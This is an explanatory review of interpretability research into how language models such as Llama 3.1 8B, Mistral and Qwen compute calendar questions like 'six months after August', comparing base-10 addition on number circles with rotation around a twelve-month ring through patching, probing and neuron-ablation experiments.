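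### What this predicts for a calendar question

Engels and colleagues pointed out that the earlier circles came from small models trained only on modular arithmetic. The new circles they found raised the possibility that large language models use the same method, an idea Feucht and colleagues later called "a natural hypothesis". This hypothesis makes three predictions about the token and layer where a model combines the start item with the offset.

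**Both inputs are on a circle whose period matches the calendar cycle.** The period should be 7 for weekdays and 12 for months, possibly with faster circles that also repeat after a week or a year. This requirement is hard for the offset to meet, because the word "four" would need a phase of 205.7° in a weekday question and 120° in a month question, while the usual number circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

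**The answer appears on the same circle.** A circular probe should be able to read the answer's phase as soon as the model has combined the inputs, with no need for later layers to convert a number into a day or month. Crossing the end of the week should be no harder than any other step, because nothing on the circle marks where the week begins. If the model averages the inputs instead of multiplying them, its answer should be least certain when the start item and offset are nearly opposite on the circle.

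If the model adds months using only a circle, it should keep no trace of the sum before it wraps. With January as 1, "six months after August" gives 8 + 6 = 14, and "one month after January" gives 1 + 1 = 2. Both are at 60° on a twelve-month circle, so later layers that read only the circle could not distinguish 14 from 2. Finding 14 with a linear probe would not refute the hypothesis, because the probe could add the 8 and the 6 itself if the activation still held both. A stronger test is to copy the combined result into an ordinary addition problem and see whether the model answers 14.

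## What does Llama compute when asked for six months after August?

Llama 3.1 8B turns August into the number 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues worked this out in May 2026, mainly by copying parts of the model's activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. The model does the addition on number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not on a circle of twelve months.

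### The questions and the errors

The researchers asked Llama about months ("What month is six months after August?"), weekdays ("What day is three days after Friday?") and hours in 24-hour time (such as four hours after 13:00). For comparison, they gave it plain sums such as "6+8=", with both numbers between 1 and 100. When the interval was no longer than one cycle, Llama answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly.

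They also tried offsets of up to two cycles, such as 24 months. Accuracy depended heavily on the sum of the start item and the offset, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

"Four months after January" (1 + 4 = 5) and "four months after November" (11 + 4 = 15) are the same 120-degree rotation on a twelve-month ring, so a model that only rotated should do equally well on both. But all of Llama's month errors came on questions that run past December, as the second does, which suggests that January still marks the start of a list.

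This is weak evidence by itself, because larger sums usually involve larger offsets, which are probably rarer in the training text. The earlier Llama 3 8B also got 143 of 144 month questions right in Engels and colleagues' test, so running past December isn't always a problem, though that test used a different prompt and compared only the scores of month names. Wording also matters a lot. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 19% of the time.

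### Finding where the inputs meet

To find where the model combines the start item and the offset, Feucht and colleagues first copied the last token's whole activation from one prompt into another. When they copied it at layer 15 from prompts like "two days after Monday" into prompts like "five days after Thursday", the model used the first prompt's offset with the second prompt's day in 81% of cases, which gives Saturday in this example. At layer 15, therefore, the last token already holds the offset but not the start day. The start day seems to arrive around layer 18, because changing the activation at the start day's own token has no effect after about layer 17.

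By then the activation already contains the offset, so copying the whole activation can't change the start day alone. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. The method starts with a guess about the algorithm and its variables, here the start item, the offset and the answer, then searches for a few directions in activation space that hold one of those variables.

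Suppose the original question is "two months after April" and the source question is "six months after October". If some set of directions holds the start month, copying only those directions from the source should turn the original question into "two months after October", and the model should answer December. The edit is

new activation = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h is the original activation and h′ is the source activation. The columns of R are the chosen directions, all perpendicular and of length 1. Rᵀ measures how far an activation extends along each of them, and R turns the difference back into a full activation. The search adjusts R until the model gives the expected answer as often as possible, while the model itself stays fixed.

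The result is scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new prompt pairs for which the edited model gives the expected answer. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score for every variable means that each edit has the same effect on the model as on the proposed algorithm. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs per task and tested on 512, using only questions that Llama answers correctly. They allowed up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. These are the best scores at layer 18:

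| Task | Start item, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP at layer 18, the score for the start month drops by about 80 points, so this MLP appears to take in the two inputs and output their combination. For addition, the same steps occur at the same layers, although the inputs are harder to separate, perhaps because the model has already begun to mix them.

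A method that searches for directions with a particular effect may find some that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a small example in which one part of a network varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while another part is connected to the output but normally inactive. Patching along a direction that combines the two changes the output by activating the second part. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a real case in which patching one such direction reduced the gap between two answers' scores by 46.7%, while replacing the entire MLP output that contained it had an effect of only 8%.

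Comparing a learned edit with a whole-activation edit is therefore a useful check. Their results agree for the offset and the answer, since copying the whole activation moves the offset at layer 15 and the answer after layer 18. The start item at the last token has no such check. The evidence for layer 18 also includes switching off individual neurons, which doesn't require editing along a learned direction.

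### No answer ring at layer 18

If Llama computed the answer by rotating the ring, the answer should lie on a ring as soon as the model has combined the inputs. Feucht and colleagues looked for this ring with the same kind of circular probe that Engels and colleagues used. At the start item, such as August, they found a ring throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer is already present after layer 18.

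The probe used only the top five principal components, so it could have missed a ring in directions with less variation. Engels and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2024. They found a clear ring at the start item, but no obvious circular pattern for the answer in the leading components at the last token.

### Copying sums into months and months into sums

A missing ring doesn't show what the model uses instead. To test whether it uses ordinary addition, Feucht and colleagues took the answer directions for months and addition, at most 24 in total, and copied the coordinates along them from a prompt such as "6+8=" into a month question. If the model also answers month questions by first computing a number, it should now answer February (14 − 12 = 2), whatever the question was.

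At layer 18, this worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three calendar tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. The edited model named a month rather than the number 14, so the later layers must have converted the sum. (In the hours task, the answers are themselves numbers.)

Copying in the other direction is an even better test, because the answer to a sum can be 14 or 2, which are the same point on a twelve-month circle. Copying the combined result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 also produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. The model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, and the edit never made a month name more likely.

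The copied directions probably hold the sum of 8 and 6, rather than the two numbers separately for later layers of the addition prompt to add, because the start month's score falls steeply after the MLP. The hours task also shows that the model adds before it wraps the result. Copying from the middle layers produces the unwrapped sum, while copying from later layers produces the wrapped hour.

The edit raises the probability of 114 as well as 14, and the 60% figure counts cases where 114 is the top answer as successes. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not specify the hundreds digit because calendar questions never involve sums in the hundreds.

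The same method works on questions Llama gets wrong. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 and the right answer is June. When the researchers copied from month questions the model had failed, the correct sum still appeared in 63% of interventions, so most of these failures seem to happen when the model converts the sum to a month, not when it adds.

The results for weekdays are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 1, the resulting numbers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5. In a later steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They have no good explanation for this and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days.

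The two numberings may be compatible, though. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10 and the following Friday is 16. The steering experiment set only the last digit for weekdays. If the model read the steered values 0 to 6 as 10 to 16, they would run from Saturday to Friday. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Steering with circles from plain addition

Feucht and colleagues then looked at how the model represents the sum. For each period from 1 to 150, they fitted two linear probes, using only addition prompts, to predict the cosine and sine of the sum's phase from the last token's activation. The probes worked best at a few periods, and the researchers focused on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions at layer 18, the sums again lay on circles with base-10 periods.

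They could then change the sum by changing its phases. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7. To change it to 6, they moved the activation to the phase for 6 on each circle:

phase for period 5: 360° × 6 / 5 = 432°, which is the same as 72°

phase for period 10: 360° × 6 / 10 = 216°

and so on for the other periods. The model should then answer June instead of July. On average, the edited answers followed the chosen number in all four tasks. Since the probes had never seen a calendar question, they could not have picked up directions that matter only for months or weekdays.

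However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that these features alone can't fully override what later layers do. Steering worked well on some questions, such as "seven months after January", but largely failed on others, such as "three months after January". The month targets ran only from 1 to 12, so this experiment didn't test whether the model turns 14 into February.

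Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the researchers' own plain-language account, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), an independent replication, found the same periods at layer 18. Steering with probes trained on addition produced the intended weekday 55% of the time and the intended month 65% of the time, against 14% and 8% by chance. Steering worked better when the circles were five times their natural size instead of ten, so part of the problem may be that the original edit was too strong.

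It is less clear how much Llama's answers depend on these particular circles. When Yudin removed all twelve probe directions at layer 18, weekday accuracy fell only from 69% to 67%, and month accuracy from 66% to 62%. In another experiment in the same write-up, removing twelve newly fitted directions at that layer cut weekday accuracy to about 25%. The two results conflict. Yudin could also fit further sets of probes after removing the first, so the model probably holds more than one copy of the sum.

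### The 28 neurons

The layer 18 MLP contains thousands of neurons, and a small group of them seems to do most of the adding. Each neuron reads the activation h in two ways and multiplies the results:

neuron's contribution = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

Here g and u are the directions the neuron reads, d is the direction it writes to, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose d lay largely within the answer directions for addition, and they chose the cut-off by eye. This gave 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. The same test gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

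The researchers then set the 28 neurons to zero, or kept them and set all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero. The results for offsets within one cycle are below. (The unedited accuracies come from a separate run and differ slightly from the earlier ones.)

| Task | Unedited | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
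| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Removing 28 neurons does far more damage than removing the thousands of others in the same MLP, so the effect isn't just from deleting neurons in general. The 28 neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. Removing them reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on prompts that began "Today is Monday" and asked what day it would be in a few days.

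Accuracy still stays well above chance without these neurons, so other parts of the model must be able to do some of the computation. The 28 neurons may also not be the complete set at layer 18. When only these 28 remained, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's activity repeats with its period as the sum increases, and the group writes to the number circle with the same period. For instance, two neurons handle odd and even numbers. Removing only these neurons shifts probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

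The same neuron responds to equivalent inputs in different tasks. For example, a neuron with period 10 shows the same pattern for "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". June and 06:00 must therefore have something in common, presumably the number 6, by the time the activation reaches this MLP.

Goodfire explains this sharing by noting that a network has a limited number of parameters, so training favors reusing them on related tasks. Sharing the number circles also lets the word "four" keep the same phases in every task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports similar sharing in Llama 3 8B, where symbolic sums, word problems and code rely on a common set of components.

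### Four hours after 18:00

Feucht and colleagues traced the question "18:00 plus four hours" through individual neurons. The sum is 22, and each group of neurons needs to compute only the remainder when 22 is divided by that group's period.

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the sum | Phase of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 + 4 = 7, leaving 2 | 144° |
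| 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12, leaving 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 18 + 4 = 22, leaving 2 | 36° |

Multiple neurons combine to give the answer. In the plane of the period-5 circle, the direction in which each period-5 neuron writes can be drawn as an arrow at a fixed angle. The question determines each arrow's length and whether it is reversed. When the researchers drew the arrows for this question and added them, the total pointed towards the phase of 22. The same happened separately on the circles for periods 2, 10 and 20.

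The multiplication inside each neuron helps it respond to particular combinations of inputs. In one period-5 neuron, the reading through g is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the reading through u is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large for a question like "six hours after 15:00". On calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between their two readings this way, and the rest mix the inputs.

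The clock method also requires multiplying two inputs, so Llama may be using something like it on the number circles. The arrows show that the neurons reach the right phase, but not that each group calculates cosines and sines exactly as the clock method does.

These four circles can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, but the circle of period 50 can.

August is month 8, so "six months after August" gives 8 + 6 = 14, which means February, as does 2. At periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the remainders of 14 are 0, 4, 4 and 14, while those of 2 are 0, 2, 2 and 2. The number circles therefore distinguish 14 from 2, as the results of the copying experiments require.

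### How does 14 become February?

The hours example needs no further step, because 22 is already a time of day. For August, the model still has to convert 14 to February, and Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how. The ring for the answer appears at layers 22 to 25, so the conversion probably happens between layer 18 and those layers.

Llama's wrong answers tend to miss by the same number of months across neighbouring sums. Separately learned links between numbers and months, such as 14 with February, wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, although they would fit Llama's lower accuracy on larger sums, which probably come up less often in text.

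Later training experiments provide some indirect evidence. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on month questions with sums of up to 96, and it answered 36.3% correctly. They then trained a small set of additional weights on questions with sums of up to 24. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy on the full range to 71.9% and made the base-10 circles at layer 18 cleaner.

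They next trained the model without using the correct answers. The only training objective was to move the start month and the offset closer to their ideal positions on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. This raised accuracy to 73.3%, which is good evidence that these circles are connected to how the model answers.

But when Todd and colleagues copied the cleaner circles alone into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most. The training must therefore have changed something useful outside the circles. It may have improved the conversion from sums to months, where many of the original errors seem to arise, but the experiment doesn't show this.

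All of this evidence concerns addition in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues did not test counting backwards, as in "four months before July", or finding the distance between two months. They also caution against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

### Why editing the ring still works

Llama's use of addition is consistent with the earlier finding that moving the start item around its ring changes the answer, because Engels and colleagues edited the ring at the start item, in early layers, and the addition happens later, at the last token.

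Suppose a researcher asks Llama for six months after August and edits its internal ring of months so that August becomes October. Llama would answer April if it rotated October 180 degrees around the ring. It would also answer April if it converted October to 10 and added 6, because 16 wraps around to month 4. Researchers therefore can't use this edit to determine which method Llama uses.

The timing also fits, since those edits stopped working at about layers 15 to 17, just before the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the addition. Engels and colleagues called the rings "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", which now looks too strong for Llama. The ring can supply the start month, but the model seems to do the addition on the number circles.

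The ring for the answer appears from about layer 22, after the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model around that ring at layer 28, so their results don't show that Llama adds by rotation either.

The connection between the start month's ring and the number 8 is still partly inferred. Engels and colleagues edited the ring in Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in Llama 3.1 8B, but neither group tracked how editing the month's ring affects the number circles at the last token. Some other part of the activation at "August" could normally help supply the 8, even if the ring is enough when a researcher averages out the rest.

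## Do other models and other calendar tasks work the same way?

Feucht and colleagues traced a calendar question through Llama 3.1 8B and found that it adds ordinary numbers, then converts the sum to a month. Nobody has traced one through another model in as much detail. Experiments on Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and other Llama models suggest that many of them combine the parts of a calendar question in a similar order, but don't establish whether those models add in base 10 or rotate around a ring.

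### A hidden ring for the answer in Mistral 7B

When Engels and colleagues applied PCA to Mistral 7B's activations at the last token, they saw no obvious ring for the answer. Information about the start day and the offset was obscuring it, so they removed that information first. Their technique, explanation via regression, predicts each activation from simple functions of the question and then examines what the prediction misses. For weekdays they used 14 yes-or-no functions, one for each start day and one for each offset. This splits the activation into

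activation for start day a and offset b = overall average + effect of a + effect of b + remainder

The 49 questions cover every combination once, so the effect of Monday is the average over the seven Monday questions minus the overall average.

At layer 25, the top two principal components of the remainder show a very clear ring of answers. Subtracting the start-day and offset effects leaves such a ring intact because the seven Monday questions have seven different answers, whose positions on the ring average to zero, and the same is true for every other start day and every offset. If the activation held only the start day on one ring and the offset on another, the remainder would be zero. The ring therefore shows that Mistral has combined the two inputs by layer 25.

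Engels and colleagues took this ring of answers as a hint that the late MLP layers use a trigonometric method such as the clock or the pizza, but it fits base-10 addition equally well. Suppose Mistral answers "five days from Thursday" by adding 4 and 5 to get 9, and then converts 9 to Tuesday. After the conversion, the activation holds Tuesday, and the regression will find the same ring. Llama 3.1 8B follows this order, with the sum at layer 18 and the answer ring in layers 22 to 25. Mistral also has 32 layers, so the conversion could have happened by layer 25.

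The regression could partly separate the two accounts at earlier layers. It would detect a sum stored on number circles but miss one stored along a straight line, because a + b is exactly an effect of a plus an effect of b. Engels and colleagues followed the remainder from layer 17 to layer 29 and found that the weekday ring accounted for a growing share of the activation, but they did not test whether it also held the sum before wrapping.

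They also used the regression to check whether attention heads supply the answer. They predicted the output of each of the ten most influential heads at the last token, first from the start item and offset alone, and then with the answer added. If a head was copying or computing the answer, the second prediction should be much better. They concluded that adding the answer made almost no difference before layer 25, so the MLPs must compute it. Their tables mostly support this, although for one head at layer 19 the share of variation explained rose from 0.40 to 0.66 in a month task. Computing the answer in the MLPs is again compatible with both accounts, since Llama's addition neurons are in an MLP too.

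Mistral does have number circles that it could use for base-10 addition. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and fitted a separate circular probe for each digit. On unseen numbers, the probes recovered every digit correctly 92% of the time in Mistral and 91% in Llama. Probes for most other bases were right less than about 20% of the time, and a single circular probe for the whole number almost always failed. The digit probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words, which is how the calendar questions give their offsets.

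Levy and Geva tested whether the circles affect the output, but only in Llama 3 8B. They moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5, as in turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Mistral has what it needs for base-10 addition, but nobody has shown that it uses this for calendar questions.

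### Inferring the offset from two dates

The conference questions that Arora and colleagues used in September 2026 don't include the offset. Given January to March and then May, the model has to answer July. It has to work out the interval from the first month to the second and add it to the third, counting around the year in both steps.

The researchers ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations in ten wordings and split the activation at the last token into

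mean + A + B + C + AB + BC + CA + ABC

This extends the idea behind the Mistral regression from two inputs to three. The A part is the average over all questions with a given first month, minus the overall mean. The AB part is the average over all questions with a given pair of first and second months, minus the overall mean and the A and B parts. The ABC part is what remains after subtracting all the others.

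If the activation holds the interval B − A, that information must be in the AB part. If we fix the first month at January and average over all twelve second months, each interval occurs once, so the interval's average contribution is the same as for any other first month. The interval therefore contributes nothing to the A part, and for the same reason nothing to the B part. Likewise, the answer, C + B − A, must be in the ABC part.

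To test whether the AB part depends only on the interval, the researchers rewrote it as a sum of waves. Each wave makes some number of full turns, p, as the first month goes through the year and another number, q, as the second month does. Moving both months forward by one leaves the interval unchanged, but shifts the phase of the wave by

30° × (p + q)

A wave therefore depends only on the interval if p + q is zero or a multiple of 12. The test score is the share of the AB part's squared size that lies in such waves. It is 1 if only the interval matters and about 0.09 for random activations. A similar score measures how much of the ABC part depends only on the answer, and chance would give about 0.008.

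In Llama 3.1 8B, all three pairwise parts scored highly in the middle layers. Around layers 17 and 18, the ABC part began to depend on the answer, and its share of the activation's variation rose sharply.

### Orderly parts that the model doesn't use

A part can score high without the model using it, so the researchers removed each part at the last token, one layer at a time. In a second experiment, they kept only one part and the mean. They counted a response as correct if the right month was among the three highest-scoring tokens. Without any edit, the model met this standard 85% of the time, and its first choice was right 62% of the time.

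| Part | Depends mainly on | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | the interval from A to B | largest loss at layers 15 to 17 | accuracy holds up until about layer 17 |
| BC | the interval from B to C | little change | accuracy falls sharply around layers 14 and 15 |
| CA | the interval from C to A | little change | accuracy falls sharply around layers 14 and 15 |
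| ABC | the answer, from about layer 18 | large loss after layer 17 | accuracy exceeds the unedited model's after layer 17 |

Keeping only the AB part works at layer 15 even though the answer also depends on the third month, because the edit affects only the last token. Later layers can still get "May" from its own position in the prompt.

The BC and CA parts are good examples of structure that the model doesn't use. The interval from March to May is irrelevant to the question, yet Llama arranges it as neatly as the interval that matters. In one control prompt, the model only had to name the month after the third date, and in another it had to name the second of three months in a list. The pairwise parts were small in these prompts but still depended on the intervals. The ABC part stayed close to zero, as it did when the original question used fruit names instead of months. These results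 suggest that pairwise order can arise just from mentioning several months together, while the part that holds the answer appears only when the task requires it.

The two useful parts are also connected. When the researchers removed the AB part at layer 15 and ran the remaining layers, the ABC part no longer rose at layer 18, and its share of the variation stayed well below normal in later layers.

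Surprisingly, accuracy improves when only the ABC part and the mean remain. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other parts may interfere with the answer in the last few layers. Removing them isn't a practical way to improve the model, since calculating the ABC part for one question requires activations from all the other combinations.

### Changing the interval

Removing a part shows that it matters, but not that the model uses its arrangement by interval. To test this, the researchers averaged the AB part over all pairs of months with the same interval. They then changed the interval with

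new activation = original activation + average for the new interval − average for the old interval

For the January to March question, changing the interval from two months to six should change the answer from July to November. These edits worked best at layers 15 to 17. A similar edit to the answer, using averages of the ABC part, began to work at layer 18. The average for the two-month interval includes both January to March and November to January, so the success of the first edit is some evidence that Llama treats these intervals as equivalent.

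The timing matches Feucht and colleagues' results for a stated offset. In their results, the offset reached the last token by layer 15, before the start item arrived around layer 18. Here the interval corresponds to the offset, and the third month corresponds to the start item. Llama 3.1 8B may therefore infer an offset from two dates and then use the same addition step.

But two findings about what the model holds at layer 18 appear to conflict. Feucht and colleagues found an ordinary sum such as 14 there, while Arora and colleagues found a part organised by the answer, in which 14 and 2 are the same. The wave test can't resolve this, because an unwrapped sum would also score well. Suppose Llama added a start month numbered 1 to 12 to an interval of 0 to 11 and placed the sum on a single number circle. The score for depending only on the wrapped answer would then be as follows. These figures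 are calculated from the definition over every combination and are not results from the paper.

| Period of the number circle | Score for depending only on the wrapped answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 61% |

All of these are far above the chance level of 0.8%. Period 2 scores perfectly because 12 is even, so wrapping never changes whether a number is odd or even. On a circle of period 10, sums that differ by 12 are only 72 degrees apart, so they look fairly similar. A sharp rise in the score at layer 18 is therefore compatible with both base-10 addition and a twelve-month ring. Copying the ABC part into an addition prompt could distinguish 14 from 2, but Arora and colleagues didn't try this.

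### From hours to months, and to six other models

The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B the same kind of question about clock times, such as an interval from 1 o'clock to 3 o'clock. In the month questions, they replaced the AB part with the matching part from the hour questions, so that 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock stood in for January and March. Removing the AB part had lowered accuracy, and this replacement restored it. Using averages from the hour questions to change the interval also changed the month answers in much the same way as before.

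This result supports Feucht and colleagues' finding that one model uses a common representation of offsets for different calendar tasks. But the hours in this experiment ran from 1 to 12, so hours and months both repeat after twelve steps. A shared twelve-step ring would explain the transfer as well as shared numbers would. Feucht and colleagues' copying between months and plain addition is stronger evidence for shared numbers, because plain addition doesn't wrap at 12.

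Direct transfer of the ABC part was less reliable. It recovered some accuracy between months and hours in the two Llama models, but helped little in most other combinations of model and task. Transfer worked much better when the researchers first rotated one task's directions to line up with the other's. Different tasks may therefore arrange their answers similarly but place them in different directions. The weaker transfer in the other models could mean that they don't convert everything to common numbers, but the models weren't all tested on the same tasks. The researchers left out hours for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral because those models split numbers into single digits, so they couldn't test transfer between months and hours, which had worked best in Llama.

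Besides Llama 3.1 8B, the study covered Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B. In every model and task tested, removing the AB part had its effect in earlier layers than removing the ABC part, while removing BC or CA changed little. The shift from AB to ABC was abrupt in most models but spread over several layers in the two Gemma models. The tasks included weekdays and the seven musical notes from A to G, so the order of steps isn't specific to months or to a cycle of twelve.

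Haim and McNamee reported a similar handover in models of quite different ability. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% of the month questions correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%. This makes it more plausible that the models share a sequence of steps, but that sequence doesn't distinguish an adder from a rotator, since both have to read the inputs before producing an answer.

### Moving activations between tasks in Qwen

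If a model uses one method for several cyclic tasks, the intermediate results of one task should be useful in another. Desai and Pendharkar tested this in November 2026 with the seven tasks that had passed their geometry test in Qwen2.5-7B. They used shifts of one or two steps, including backward shifts, which Feucht and colleagues had not tested.

For each task, they first looked for a circuit, here meaning a small set of MLP neurons in layer 20 that can do most of that layer's work for the task. They measured the model's performance by its margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The score for a circuit is

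(margin with only the circuit − margin with no neurons) / (full margin − margin with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means setting the whole layer's MLP neurons to zero at the last token. All seven circuits scored at least 0.80 on the prompts used to select them, but only three did so on new prompts. The other four may partly reflect the wording of the original prompts.

The transfer experiment then involved two tasks, for example months as the source and weekdays as the target:

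1. Run a weekday question and set the neurons of the month circuit to zero.
2. Find a month question whose start item is at nearly the same point in its cycle.
3. Copy the values of the same neurons from the month question into the weekday question, and measure how much of the lost margin returns.

A score of 1 means the copied values restore the whole loss, and 0 means they restore none of it. The score averaged 0.651 higher when the month question used the same shift as the weekday question, such as one step forward, than when it used a different shift. This average covers 42 pairs of source and target tasks and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.474 to 0.838. The interval may be too narrow because the 42 pairs reuse the same seven circuits.

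So the copied values contain something about the shift that another task can use, but it is less clear how precise this information is. For the different shift, the researchers used the first available option in the order −2, −1, +1, +2. If −2 was always available, they compared every forward question with a donor that moved two steps back, and the score would reflect a change in direction as well as size.

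Two further controls make the result look weaker. One used a donor from the opposite side of the cycle, and the other used a random set of neurons. The matching donor beat the average of all three controls by 0.252. Since it beat the different-shift donor by 0.651, it must have beaten the other two by only about 0.05 on average, assuming that both figures cover the same comparisons:

(3 × 0.252 − 0.651) / 2 = 0.05

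Most of the contrast seems to come from different-shift donors doing badly, not from matching donors doing much better than every alternative. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the other two controls, so one could have done much better than the other.

The opposite-side control matters for the comparison with base-10 addition. The researchers matched items by their position in the cycle, so Thursday was paired with June. One step forward leads to Friday and July, which are close together on a shared ring but are numbers 5 and 7 when Monday and January both count as 1. If the tasks share a ring, matching donors should work and donors from the opposite side should fail. If they share numbers instead, even the matching donor should often supply the wrong sum. The published averages can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

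### Do different neurons mean different methods?

The circuits shared few neurons. The median overlap was 0.122, where overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 22% of their neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the neurons for months, weekdays and hours were almost all among the 28 addition neurons.

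The low overlap doesn't show that Qwen uses a different method for each task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models, all for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but a core shared across most of the frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and internal activations were interchangeable between conditions. Even repeated searches under the same condition produced different circuits. They conclude that a search can pick one of many equivalent sets of components, so a difference in structure doesn't establish a difference in method.

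Their search method, models and task all differed from Desai and Pendharkar's, so the result is a reason for caution about the 0.122 but doesn't explain it. It would be useful to measure the overlap between circuits found for the same Qwen task with different random seeds. If that overlap were also low, the differences between the tasks' circuits would mean little.

The transfer experiment also suggests that the Qwen circuits are less separate than they look. It removed the source circuit's neurons while the model did the target task, and excluded examples where this hardly changed the margin. In the remaining examples, neurons selected for months, for instance, affected weekday answers even though most of them were not in the weekday circuit.

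Desai and Pendharkar also measured how each circuit's output moved the activation within its task's fitted ring. Circuits with more similar movements did not transfer better (correlation 0.031). This counts slightly against the idea that the ring provides the common method, although errors in fitting the rings could have hidden a real relationship. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which the base-10 finding was made, had only ten usable comparisons. The researchers had required twelve in advance, so the experiment doesn't reliably test the finding in that model.

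The questions may also have been too easy to show how Qwen adds. A successor head could supply the month after June without the model computing 6 + 1. With larger shifts, such as six months after August, base-10 addition and rotation would be more likely to produce different intermediate results.
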